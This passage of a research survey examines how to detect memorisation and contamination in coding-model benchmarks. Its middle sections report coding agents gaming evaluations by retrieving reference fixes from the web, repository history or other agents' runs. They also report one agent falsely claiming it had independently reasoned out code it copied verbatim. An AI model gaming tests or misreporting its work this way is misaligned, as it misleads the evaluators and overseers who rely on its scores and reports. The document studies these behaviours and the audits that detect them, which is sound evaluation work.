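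The screen can also miss memorisation, because a model that shows no memory of a program when tested may still recall parts of it while working for hours on the task, with the program's own output as a reminder. On the main MirrorCode leaderboard, models write each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which partly addresses verbatim copying. Far less public code exists in Ada, so a model is unlikely to have a memorised Ada version to copy. As with ProgramBench, it could still translate what it remembers from another language.

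### Combining shared text with a reading of the run

Checking for shared text misses cases where a model recalls a solution but writes it in different words. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) therefore also had a model read the record of each run. They had coding agents rebuild three published scientific AI tools, two of which have public code, from either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each tool. Four models made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 runs.

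Their overlap measure, which is stricter than 12-token containment, is the share of tokens in the agent's code that lie inside an exact match of at least 25 tokens with the original. This excludes most short boilerplate, but one renamed variable every 20 tokens would reduce the score to zero. The highest average was 6.3%, which Claude Opus 5 scored on the oldest and most widely copied tool when given only the abstract. On the other tool with public code, no average exceeded 0.3%. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from E2E-SWE, because the same code would usually score lower on this measure.

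The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for details of the original that the agent could not have found in the material it received. Its instructions were to ignore standard design choices and to label a run "clear" only if the agent accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in another 17. All 7 clear cases involved the oldest tool, which also had the most shared text.

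The suggestive labels are less reliable. Three of them concern the tool whose code has never been public, so the model could not have memorised that code. It might have remembered an online discussion of the tool, but in all three runs it also had the full paper, and the judge may have mistaken a detail from the paper for recall. The judge also flagged more runs with the full paper (14 of 36) than with only the abstract (10 of 36). If it were detecting recall alone, there would be little reason to expect more flags when the agent had more information. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that the agents were drawing on details in the paper.

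The two measures sometimes disagree about the same runs. On the oldest tool, the judge found suggestive evidence in five of six runs by the model Qwen3.8-2.4T, even though that model's average overlap was 0.2% or less. The model may have recalled the design and written it in its own words, or the judge may have been wrong. Shared text is also ambiguous. The agents had no general internet access but could install software packages, so an agent could in principle have looked up a matching passage in a package that contains a copy of the tool instead of recalling it.

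On the oldest tool, the three combinations of model and source material with the highest average overlap also had the three highest average scores. Opus 5 reached 101.0% of the original's performance with only the abstract, and 109.5% with the full paper, where its overlap was 1.6%. Kimi K3 reached 92.0% with the full paper and an overlap of 2.7%. Recalled code may have helped these models, but a more capable model might also both score higher and remember more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% with the full paper, almost as much as Kimi K3, with an overlap of only 0.2%. Opus 5 scored higher in the condition where its overlap was lower, but the full paper also gave it more information. Each average comes from only three runs, which is too few to separate these explanations.

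## Checking the record of a run for answers that were looked up

Even a word-for-word match with the public source doesn't prove memorisation if the agent could have opened that source during the test. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tests them on changes that its own engineers have already finished. One solution by the model Composer 2.5 looked suspiciously like the original. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, found from the work log that the agent had searched the company's pull requests and copied the finished change into its own files.

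The agent had read the answer and didn't have to work it out, so its success is poor evidence of either memorisation or programming ability. Any overlap measure would have given its solution a high score, and someone who saw only the code might have blamed memorisation.

Looking up a fix is easier to detect than recalling one because the agent has to run a command to do it. The software that runs the test records each command and its output, so a human or model auditor can search this record for the point where the agent opened the fix. The model that read the ReproBAIT runs was checking for recall, which leaves no such entry.

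### Where agents find the fix

The most obvious place for an agent to look up an answer is the public web, where it can open the merged pull request or the current version of the repaired file. It may also find the answer in the test environment, because some benchmarks ship each repository with its full history, including commits made after the bug report. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found agents installing newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair.

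Agents can look up the original solution or copy another agent's answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, disguised each task's source, but in an early version agents still retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs. In a further 6%, they copied from other agents' earlier runs on the same machine. *Glasseek* (2026) describes similar cases with text questions, in which one search agent opened a file containing the reference answer and another found a previous agent's answer in a published evaluation log.

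Telling agents not to look up answers reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on hacking puzzles and found cheating, mostly by looking up answers, in 33.0% of runs without a warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning. Blocking access is more reliable. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without a network connection and removes all repository history after the bug report. But *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed enforced isolation at the network level.

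### Cursor's audit

In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. SWE-bench Pro also has 731 public tasks. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model read the task description and the full record of each run. It didn't see whether the run had passed, so it couldn't treat success as suspicious.

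The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Across all the runs, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%.

Cursor then reran the benchmark, deleting the history before the agent started and blocking network access except to a list of sites for installing software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

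| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored about three points more than Opus 4.6 with open access but more than four points less without it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on that benchmark, depending on the effort setting.

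Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Claude, and the article recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result Cursor had little reason to invent.

The exact rates are less certain. Jain doesn't report checking the auditor's verdicts against human judgments. Cursor also used copies of some test environments made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history. Agents tried to look up answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so another team could get a different rate from the same model with a different prompt.

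### Why the look-up rate and the score drop differ

The audit counts the runs in which the agent retrieved the fix. The restricted rerun estimates how many of those runs would have failed if the agent hadn't retrieved it, which can be a much smaller number.

With open access, Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and it had retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. With restrictions it solved about 534, or 103 fewer. If all 103 lost successes had depended on look-up, the model needed it in about 26% of the 401 cases. In the others, it apparently looked up a fix it could have produced anyway. Counting all 401 as failures would leave a score of 32%, far below the 73% it scored with restrictions.

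The 26% is a rough estimate, because the restrictions may also have kept the agent from using some legitimate help, such as online documentation, and because results vary between runs.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) give a more direct figure. While revising the benchmark, they found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model therefore depended on look-up for about a third of these successes, close to the estimate from Cursor's numbers.

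Some of the points an agent loses without web access may come from tasks that OpenAI judged broken, because a looked-up fix can supply a name or exact message that the task description omits. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much such omissions matter on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of a project whose tests depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts whose tests did not. An agent that fails such a task after losing web access may therefore have failed only because the description was incomplete.

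Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and blocked network access. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. Opus 5 is newer than the model Cursor audited, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but it did well without looking up answers.

Training also affects how often a model looks things up. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports on two versions of a Qwen model, one of which was penalised during training when a monitor detected shortcuts such as searching for the original fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the version without the penalty triggered the monitor in 51.5% of its runs. Those runs passed only slightly more often than its other runs, 80% of the time compared with 75%. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Pro, where 67% of the runs that triggered the monitor passed, compared with 48% of the others.

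Discarding every flagged success on Verified would reduce the first version's score from 77.8% to 36.5%. The penalised version, which triggered the monitor in only 2.1% of its runs, scored 65.0% after the same deduction. This suggests that 36.5% is much too low an estimate of what the first version could have scored without shortcuts, although the comparison can't give an exact figure because the two versions were trained differently.

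A success that survives the restrictions may still depend on memory, so Opus 4.8's 73.0% combines ability with whatever the model could recall.

### How far other audits agree

Other teams have confirmed that agents look up fixes, but the rates they report vary widely. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) examined runs with open access by DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude models. The table compares its results with those of the other audits.

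| Audit | Runs examined | Share with look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | 731 by Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% on the web, 9% in the history |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 439 by DeepSeek and Qwen models | 71% |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 445 by Claude models | 1% |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 by Claude Opus 5 | 4% downloaded the task's repository |
| Rajendhran | 339 by various agents | 14% |

Claude models appear near both ends of this range, so a high rate for one model in one setup doesn't mean the whole family has a high rate. CAISI's 2025 figure was lower still. Models succeeded by looking up a solution in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified records, which include runs by older models.

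In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 96% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This gap could overstate or understate the benefit of look-up, because the agents chose when to search. *GameLogicBench* (2026) offers a better comparison because it paired runs with the network open and runs with it sealed. Four of its five agent setups retrieved the original source code when the network was open, and all four solved more tasks than they did with it sealed.

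The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, examined SWE-bench Pro runs in which the repository's full history was available. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each read the answer in more than 12% of the runs reviewed. Such runs made up 25% of Opus 4.6's passes, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Yet in Cursor's test, removing the history lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point.

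Both findings could be true if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up fixes it could have written itself. But AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes the 25% in its summary of a Datacurve talk as attempts to recover the fix, and does not say how many succeeded. The two companies may also have used different prompts.

The auditors can make mistakes too. In *ResearchGym* (2026), people checked a model's verdicts on 46 research runs and found that every run it had flagged involved real cheating, though it may have missed others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several reviewing models and giving them the intended solution, which reduced false alarms in CAISI's own audits. Defining look-up narrowly also helps, because opening the page that contains the answer is much stronger evidence than visiting the website that hosts it.

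### What the written reasoning adds

Many models write out some reasoning between their actions, and this *reasoning trace* can explain why an agent opened a page. In one *Glasseek* case, the agent wrote that a dataset might contain the puzzle and then opened the dataset.

A trace can also reveal recall if the model mentions a detail of the public solution that it hasn't seen during the run, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter. An auditor has to check the earlier steps, because the agent may have found the detail in one of them. Jain describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the test environment, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. An auditor who read only that conclusion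 might have mistaken it for recall.

A model's account of its own work can also be false. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, audited agents that were repairing security flaws for a leaderboard run by the security company Endor Labs. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found a repaired copy of the Mako library among the installed packages. It wrote that this copy confirmed a solution it had "reasoned out independently", and then reproduced the code character for character, including a comment. The record before it found the copy contained no draft or hypothesis of a solution.

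Compagna attributed 137 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating to recall from training, 6 to repaired copies in the workspace, and the rest to repository history or the web. The evidence for recall was that the patches contained long comments from the original fixes, occasional typos, and official identifiers for security flaws that weren't in the task description. In a repair to a component of Plone, a system for managing websites, the model reproduced the original comments about which file types a browser may display. Such details are good evidence of recall if the record shows that the agent had no other way to find them, though they don't show that the model needed to remember the fix to succeed.

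A trace that mentions no earlier fix is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one. A model can output a memorised line of code without noting that it is memorised, and its weights don't record which document each line came from. Compagna's prompt also banned recovering an existing fix, which may have discouraged models from mentioning one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it goes on to do. It also reports preliminary evidence that the model sometimes took account of how its work would be graded without writing that it had. This evidence concerns grading rather than memory, but it shows that a generally reliable record of a model's reasoning can still omit something that influenced the answer.

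## Comparing models and examples with and without exposure

The record of a run can show that a model recalled a fix, but not that it would have failed without exposure to that fix. To test that, researchers can train pairs of models, one with the solution in its training data and one without, or compare a single model's results on items that were and were not in its training data.

### Counterfactual memorisation

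The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed such a measure in 2020 for models that sort items into categories. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. The *counterfactual memorisation* of a text x is the difference between how well models do on x after training with it and after training without it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

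Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is any measure of performance, such as the chance of passing the tests. E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs.

The table applies the formula to three tasks, with invented success rates.

| Task | Success with exposure | Success without | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the delivery-fee function from its name | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
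| Fix a clearly described bug | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Return the largest number in a list | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All the successes on the delivery fee depend on exposure, and none of those on the list do. For the bug, exposure accounts for a third of the successes (0.3 ÷ 0.9), assuming exposure never makes the model fail. The formula can't show how exposure helped. The model may have stored the fix or learned a technique from it that also works elsewhere.

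Two training runs on the same data differ by chance, so Zhang and colleagues compared many models rather than just two. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the collection's roughly two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in the collection. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly.

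Unusual texts, such as articles in capital letters, scored highest. Texts with many near-duplicates scored low, because a model that hadn't seen one copy had usually seen another. Public solutions often have many copies too. If a developer removed one copy of a popular Django fix from the training data, the model would probably do just as well, even if it had memorised the fix. The developer would have to remove every copy to learn whether the model needed exposure to the fix.

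Nobody trains hundreds of frontier models for such a test. A cheaper substitute is to compare models released before a benchmark with models released after it. Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that this rarely works, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. Among 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as the unexposed group. In a larger set of 69 models, the few unexposed models were old and weak. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, exposure appeared to help or harm depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the questions.

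### Functions that only the exposed model reproduces

Meeus and colleagues found a better substitute in open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Their target and reference models share most of their training, but only the target went through a later stage that included the functions under study. For OLMo-3, with 32 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the reference is the model before that stage. For StarCoder, it is the base model before extra training on Python, and for CrystalCoder, it is an earlier checkpoint.

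The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the later training data. These were in Python for all four models, and also in Java, C, Rust and Go for OLMo-3. A small language model kept only functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. This left up to 5,000 per dataset.
2. They gave both models the function's signature (its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what it should do. Each model wrote the rest.
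3. A coding agent built an environment in which the original and both new versions could run, with stand-ins for any outside services, and compared their behaviour. The inputs had to exercise at least 80% of the original's lines and produce at least two different results.
4. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met the three conditions given earlier: the target's version behaved like the original, its text was not a near-verbatim match, and the reference's version did not behave like the original.

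In one example, the original function contains fixed values for particular cities, which, like the delivery fee, can't be inferred from the signature. OLMo-3-32B wrote a differently structured function that gave the same result as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version never did.

For OLMo-3-32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates in C and Rust. The range was 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. By comparison, 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were near-verbatim matches for the target only.

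The two kinds of test mostly flag different functions. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the agents flagged. About two-thirds of the functions with closely matching text did not behave like the original, because the match was mostly boilerplate or a small difference changed the result. A search for copied text can therefore miss memorised logic and flag answers that don't work.

Running the code took two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also tried faster methods. The best was a judge model that read both versions. It found 68% of the functions that behaved alike and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. About 2% of the functions in this test behaved alike, so among 5,000 functions, the judge would flag about 67 correctly and 49 wrongly. It can therefore help choose which functions to test, but it is not reliable enough to settle individual cases.

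The reference models are only approximately unexposed, which could bias the results in either direction. The later training stage contained much more than the sampled functions, so the target may have improved at programming in general. Some of the functions were also in the earlier training data, and the method would not count any that the reference had already memorised.

Chance probably explains little of the difference between the models' results. In the overlap figures given earlier, the target completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, and the reference completed 1.2%. The target alone completed 0.5%, so the reference alone completed only about 0.1%. If the models differed only by chance, these last two figures should be about equal.

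It is less clear that the target model memorised individual functions. When it wrote code that behaved like the original function but was worded differently, that function had an average of 83 differently worded near-duplicates in the later training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. With so many variants, the model may have learned a common routine, which is closer to general programming knowledge than to memory of one solution.

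We also can't infer from the percentages how many benchmark successes depend on memory. Meeus and colleagues chose functions that are hard to guess and withheld any description of them. A benchmark task describes what the code should do, which makes success without memory more likely.

### When the model has seen the bug

Exposure can also teach a model the wrong answer. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied 16,899 one-statement bugs in Java projects and the fixes programmers later made. They tested three sizes of StarCoder2 and two other small models, and searched for the buggy and fixed versions in The Stack v2, the models' main source of code. The search used a compact index of 50-character sequences sampled from the dataset.

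| Version found in the training data | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 67% |
| Both | 13% |
| Only the bug | 7% |
| Only the fix | 14% |

All the fixes had been public, but the search found only 27% of them. Some were probably missing because the dataset leaves out code with restrictive licences, and the search may have missed others because later edits changed the lines around them. This weakens the assumption that anything on GitHub is in the training data, at least for obscure one-line fixes.

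The researchers then gave each model the code before the faulty statement, let it continue five times, and checked for exact matches with the buggy line or the fix. In every group, the models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fix. They did so most often when only the bug was in the training data, and exposure to the fix alone helped little or not at all.

The models' probabilities show a similar pattern. When neither version was in the data, StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher average log-likelihood than the bug in 57% of pairs. This rose to 62% when only the fix was in the data, and fell to 44% when only the bug was. Two other ways of combining the probabilities were at least as sensitive to exposure. But when the researchers compared only the least likely token in each version, the model favoured the fix in every group.

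Exposure can't explain the whole preference for bugs, since the models also preferred the buggy version when they had seen neither. A programmer once wrote the buggy line at that point in the code, so it is often a natural continuation. Unlike a bug report, the prompt also contained no hint that anything was wrong.

The groups also differ in ways other than exposure. Bugs whose fix was missing from the data had survived for an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 4,735 for pairs with neither version. Long-lived bugs may look the most natural to both programmers and models. The index can also misclassify pairs, because a 50-character match may cover only code that the bug and the fix share.

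Still, the result suggests that exposure can hurt as well as help. A model trained on a project's old code may reproduce the fault it is supposed to repair, and so score lower than it would have without exposure.

### Inserting test items at random

Group differences matter less if researchers decide at random which items the model sees. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of open models built for this purpose. The main set has eight models in four pairs, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary English text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions added.

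The researchers randomly assigned each added item to appear between 0 and 256 times, most often 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. They first removed documents from the ordinary text that already contained any of the items. The additions made up less than 0.1% of the training data, and the perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests. A difference between items with 0 and 16 copies is therefore very likely due to the copies rather than to how easy or popular the items are.

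With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item, and the models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects on a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes efficient use of a fixed computing budget.

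| Parameters | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest. Developers now usually train on many more tokens per parameter, so the copies make up a smaller share of the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a model similar in size to the largest one here trained on several times as many tokens (210 billion). For that model, four copies added only about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19.

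A model needs to see more copies of a problem in training to write out a full solution than to choose an answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added the 5,000 problems and solutions of MATH, a set of competition problems, to their models' training data up to 3,162 times. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

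This kind of memory was fragile. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, since one wrong token can lead to more errors. When the models chose their tokens more randomly, at a setting that many chatbots use, scores after 1,000 copies fell by a factor of about 40. But the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no problems without exposure. A capable model that makes a mistake while reproducing a memorised solution may still be able to work out the rest.

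### What later training does to the memory

A model's advantage on questions it has seen gradually fades as it trains on new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then trained it on about 12 billion further tokens. By the end, the model no longer had an advantage even on questions inserted 144 times. In a larger test with OLMo-7B, inserting four copies of several benchmarks raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

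Memorisation depends on when in training a model sees the copies. Hubble models that saw the items only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them at the end of training, while models that saw them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the copies of a popular fix are probably spread fairly evenly too.

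However, a gain that disappears can return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they included five copies of GSM8K and MBPP in the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the exposed and unexposed versions scored about the same.

They then trained both versions further on separate practice problems, using either worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In almost every case, the exposed version now scored at least 2 points higher, and in one case 4 points higher. The memory had survived, although the earlier test did not detect it. These gaps are small, and the error margins don't cover chance differences between training runs, but the pattern was similar for maths and code.

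After reinforcement learning, the exposed versions also did somewhat better on related benchmarks they had not seen, so part of their gain was useful skill. After training on worked examples, they did better only on the benchmarks they had been exposed to.

Further training can weaken the effects of exposure rather than restore them. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their heavily exposed models on other MATH problems, the models became worse at predicting the memorised solutions. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that extensive training on a coding task removed the advantage of exposure from a small model, whereas a short round left it visible. The amount of later training may explain why these results differ from those of Kocyigit and Yildirim, whose practice phase was limited.

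Yang and colleagues also tested whether the problem and the solution have to appear together in the training data. They tested two larger models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, on code from their training data and on slightly altered versions that were not in it. When a description and its code had appeared as a pair, the models' code was 5.6% to 21.8% more similar to the reference code than it was on the altered versions. Training on only the description, only the code, or both in separate places made no significant difference.

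This suggests that a pull request containing both the bug report and the fix is a greater risk than a repaired file alone. However, the measure was similarity to the reference code, not whether the code worked. The alterations may also have made the comparison tasks less natural.

### Gains on questions the model never saw

Comparing seen and unseen items within one model can underestimate the effect of exposure, because training on some items of a benchmark may also improve accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, using worked answers written by a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. When they trained it on exact copies of MBPP exercises, accuracy rose by 17 points on the seen half and by 9 on the unseen half. Comparing the two halves within this model would show a difference of 8 points, less than half of the gain on the seen items.

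With reworded equivalents, the unseen half improved more than the seen half (7 points versus 2), which memory of individual exercises can't explain. Related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model seems to have learned how to handle this kind of exercise.

The Hubble models showed little carry-over of this sort. On most benchmarks, the perturbed models did no better than the standard ones on questions with zero copies, and they did worse on WinoGrande, which tests understanding of ambiguous sentences. Benchmark questions were a tiny part of the perturbed models' long training run, while Spiesberger and colleagues trained on little else in the final stage.

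Exposure even reduced accuracy on some WinoGrande questions. When the model had seen the questions in multiple-choice form but the test asked it to fill in a blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. As with the Java bugs, the model had memorised something that did not fit the task.

Other models can use what they memorised even when the wording changes. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact text of 100 GSM8K questions. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen. Schaeffer and colleagues' models, however, failed almost every reworded problem, probably because they could barely do any mathematics and so could succeed only by reproducing the memorised text word for word.

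Even large gains from exposure can be smaller than those from ordinary training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 unrelated examples. It averaged 53.3% when a training set of similar size included three copies of each benchmark, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million unrelated examples with no copies. The model with the highest average had not trained on the tests, so a high score was not a sign of exposure.

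None of these experiments inserted a fix for a real repository into training data and then had an agent repair the bug. We can't apply their numbers directly to frontier models, which are far larger, which strengthens memory, but also train on far more text, which weakens it. Frontier models repairing a bug also receive a bug report and the code, so they have more ways to succeed without memory than a small model answering a quiz question.

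A developer could test this directly by training a second, otherwise identical model on the same data with every copy of a random half of the SWE-bench fixes removed. If the original model's lead over the second were larger on the removed half than on the other half, the difference between the two leads would measure how much exposure to those fixes had raised its score.

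## Testing on new, private, altered and unsolved tasks

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model without the SWE-bench fixes, but they can give it tasks whose solutions it can't have seen. If it does much worse on these than on equally hard public tasks, some of its success on the public ones probably depended on earlier exposure to them. The main challenge is making sure the two sets are equally hard.

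### Tasks from before and after the training cut-off

Researchers can look for unseen tasks by sorting them by date, as Horace He did informally for GPT-4 with twenty Codeforces problems. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) did this systematically, continually collecting problems from contest websites and recording when each one appeared. It found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published since September 2023 than on earlier ones. Their scores on problems from other contest sites changed little over the same months. The drop is therefore more likely to come from exposure to LeetCode solutions than from a general weakness on new problems, which would probably have lowered scores on the other sites too.

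When there is no such comparison, a lower score on new tasks may only mean that they are harder. A second model with a later training cut-off can help to separate the two explanations:

effect of exposure ≈ (old score − new score for the earlier model) − (old score − new score for the later model)

Suppose a model trained on data up to 2024 solves 70% of the tasks from 2023 and 50% of those from 2025, while a model trained on data up to 2026 solves 80% and 72%. The later model was exposed to both sets, so its 8-point drop suggests that the newer tasks are harder. The other 12 points of the earlier model's 20-point drop could then be due to its exposure to only the 2023 tasks. This calculation assumes that the difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If the later model is also stronger, its score may fall by less, and the calculation would then overstate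 the effect of exposure.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) used a date split without such a second model. The team collected 1,318 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers, mapped them to 134 open-source Java projects, and gave 482 of the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two models from 2024. The models first answered without seeing any project code. Both models then compared every answer with the accepted one and scored it from 1 to 10.

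Claude's average score was 6.59 on questions from before its training cut-off and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Both drops are too large to plausibly be due to chance, and Alebachew and colleagues attribute them to memorised Stack Overflow answers.

Memorisation could well have contributed, but the newer questions may also have been harder. Developers now ask a chatbot many of their questions first, so those that still reach Stack Overflow may be ones chatbots answer badly. New questions can also concern software released after the cut-off, which a model would know less about even if it had never memorised an answer. Giving the models access to the project's code raised the average from 6.59 to 7.00 on the older questions and from 5.44 to 5.68 on the newer ones, which did not close the gap.

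The scoring also favours memorisation, because the judges compared each answer with the accepted one. A model that repeated the accepted answer could outscore one that found a different but equally good solution. The study also puts GPT-4o's cut-off at 1 June 2024 but used a version released in May, so the "before" group must include a few questions the model had not seen. That would make the measured drop too small.

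### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Alebachew and colleagues also had Claude answer questions about the project using search tools that retrieved code from it. Claude averaged 6.95 when it could combine this code with its own knowledge, and 6.11 when they told it to rely only on what the tools retrieved.

The size of this drop is uncertain. The 6.95 matches the average of the two judges' scores (6.45 and 7.45), but the paper's description of its method implies that only one judge scored the answers behind the 6.11. Using only that judge's scores, the drop would be about 0.3 or 1.3 points, depending on which judge it was.

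It is also doubtful that Claude ignored its own knowledge as instructed. The keyword search had matched some questions to the wrong project, and the researchers kept these questions as controls. The retrieved code could hardly help with them, so a model that ignored its own knowledge should have scored close to the minimum, yet Claude averaged 5.60. It must still have been using what it knew about Java and its libraries, and perhaps the answers themselves. The instruction can't separate memorised answers from general knowledge, because it forbids both and the model can't reliably ignore either.

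The researchers give examples of answers nearly identical to the accepted ones, but these vary in strength as evidence. In one, the model advised replacing Java's basic `int` type with `Integer`, which can also hold an empty value. That is the standard remedy, and many Java programmers would word it the same way. In another, the model used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour", which is a feature name in the documentation for WireMock, the tool in question. Longer matching passages of distinctive explanation would be better evidence.

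### Code that was never published

Tasks from private repositories don't have to be new, because even an old fix can't have been in a model's training data if nobody outside the company has seen it. In addition to its public tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has 276 that Deng and colleagues made from the private code of 18 start-ups. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%.

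With these numbers of tasks, each difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so GPT-5's drop is probably real, but Claude's could be chance. Neither drop shows that the models had memorised public fixes. A start-up's code has no public documentation, forum answers or tutorials for a model to be trained on, so a model could do worse on it even if it had never memorised a fix. The private tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual code or vaguer descriptions. Some of the public tasks are faulty, which lowers the public score and may hide part of the difference.

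Popularity may contribute to the gap, since training data contains more material about popular projects. Alebachew and colleagues found only weak correlations between their models' scores and a project's popularity. But every project in their dataset had at least 958 stars on GitHub, so we can infer little from this about code that no model was trained on.

Developers can see private tasks when someone runs the test on their servers, and some have access for other reasons. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI, which funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, has access to some of its unpublished problems and solutions. This doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to trust the company on that point.

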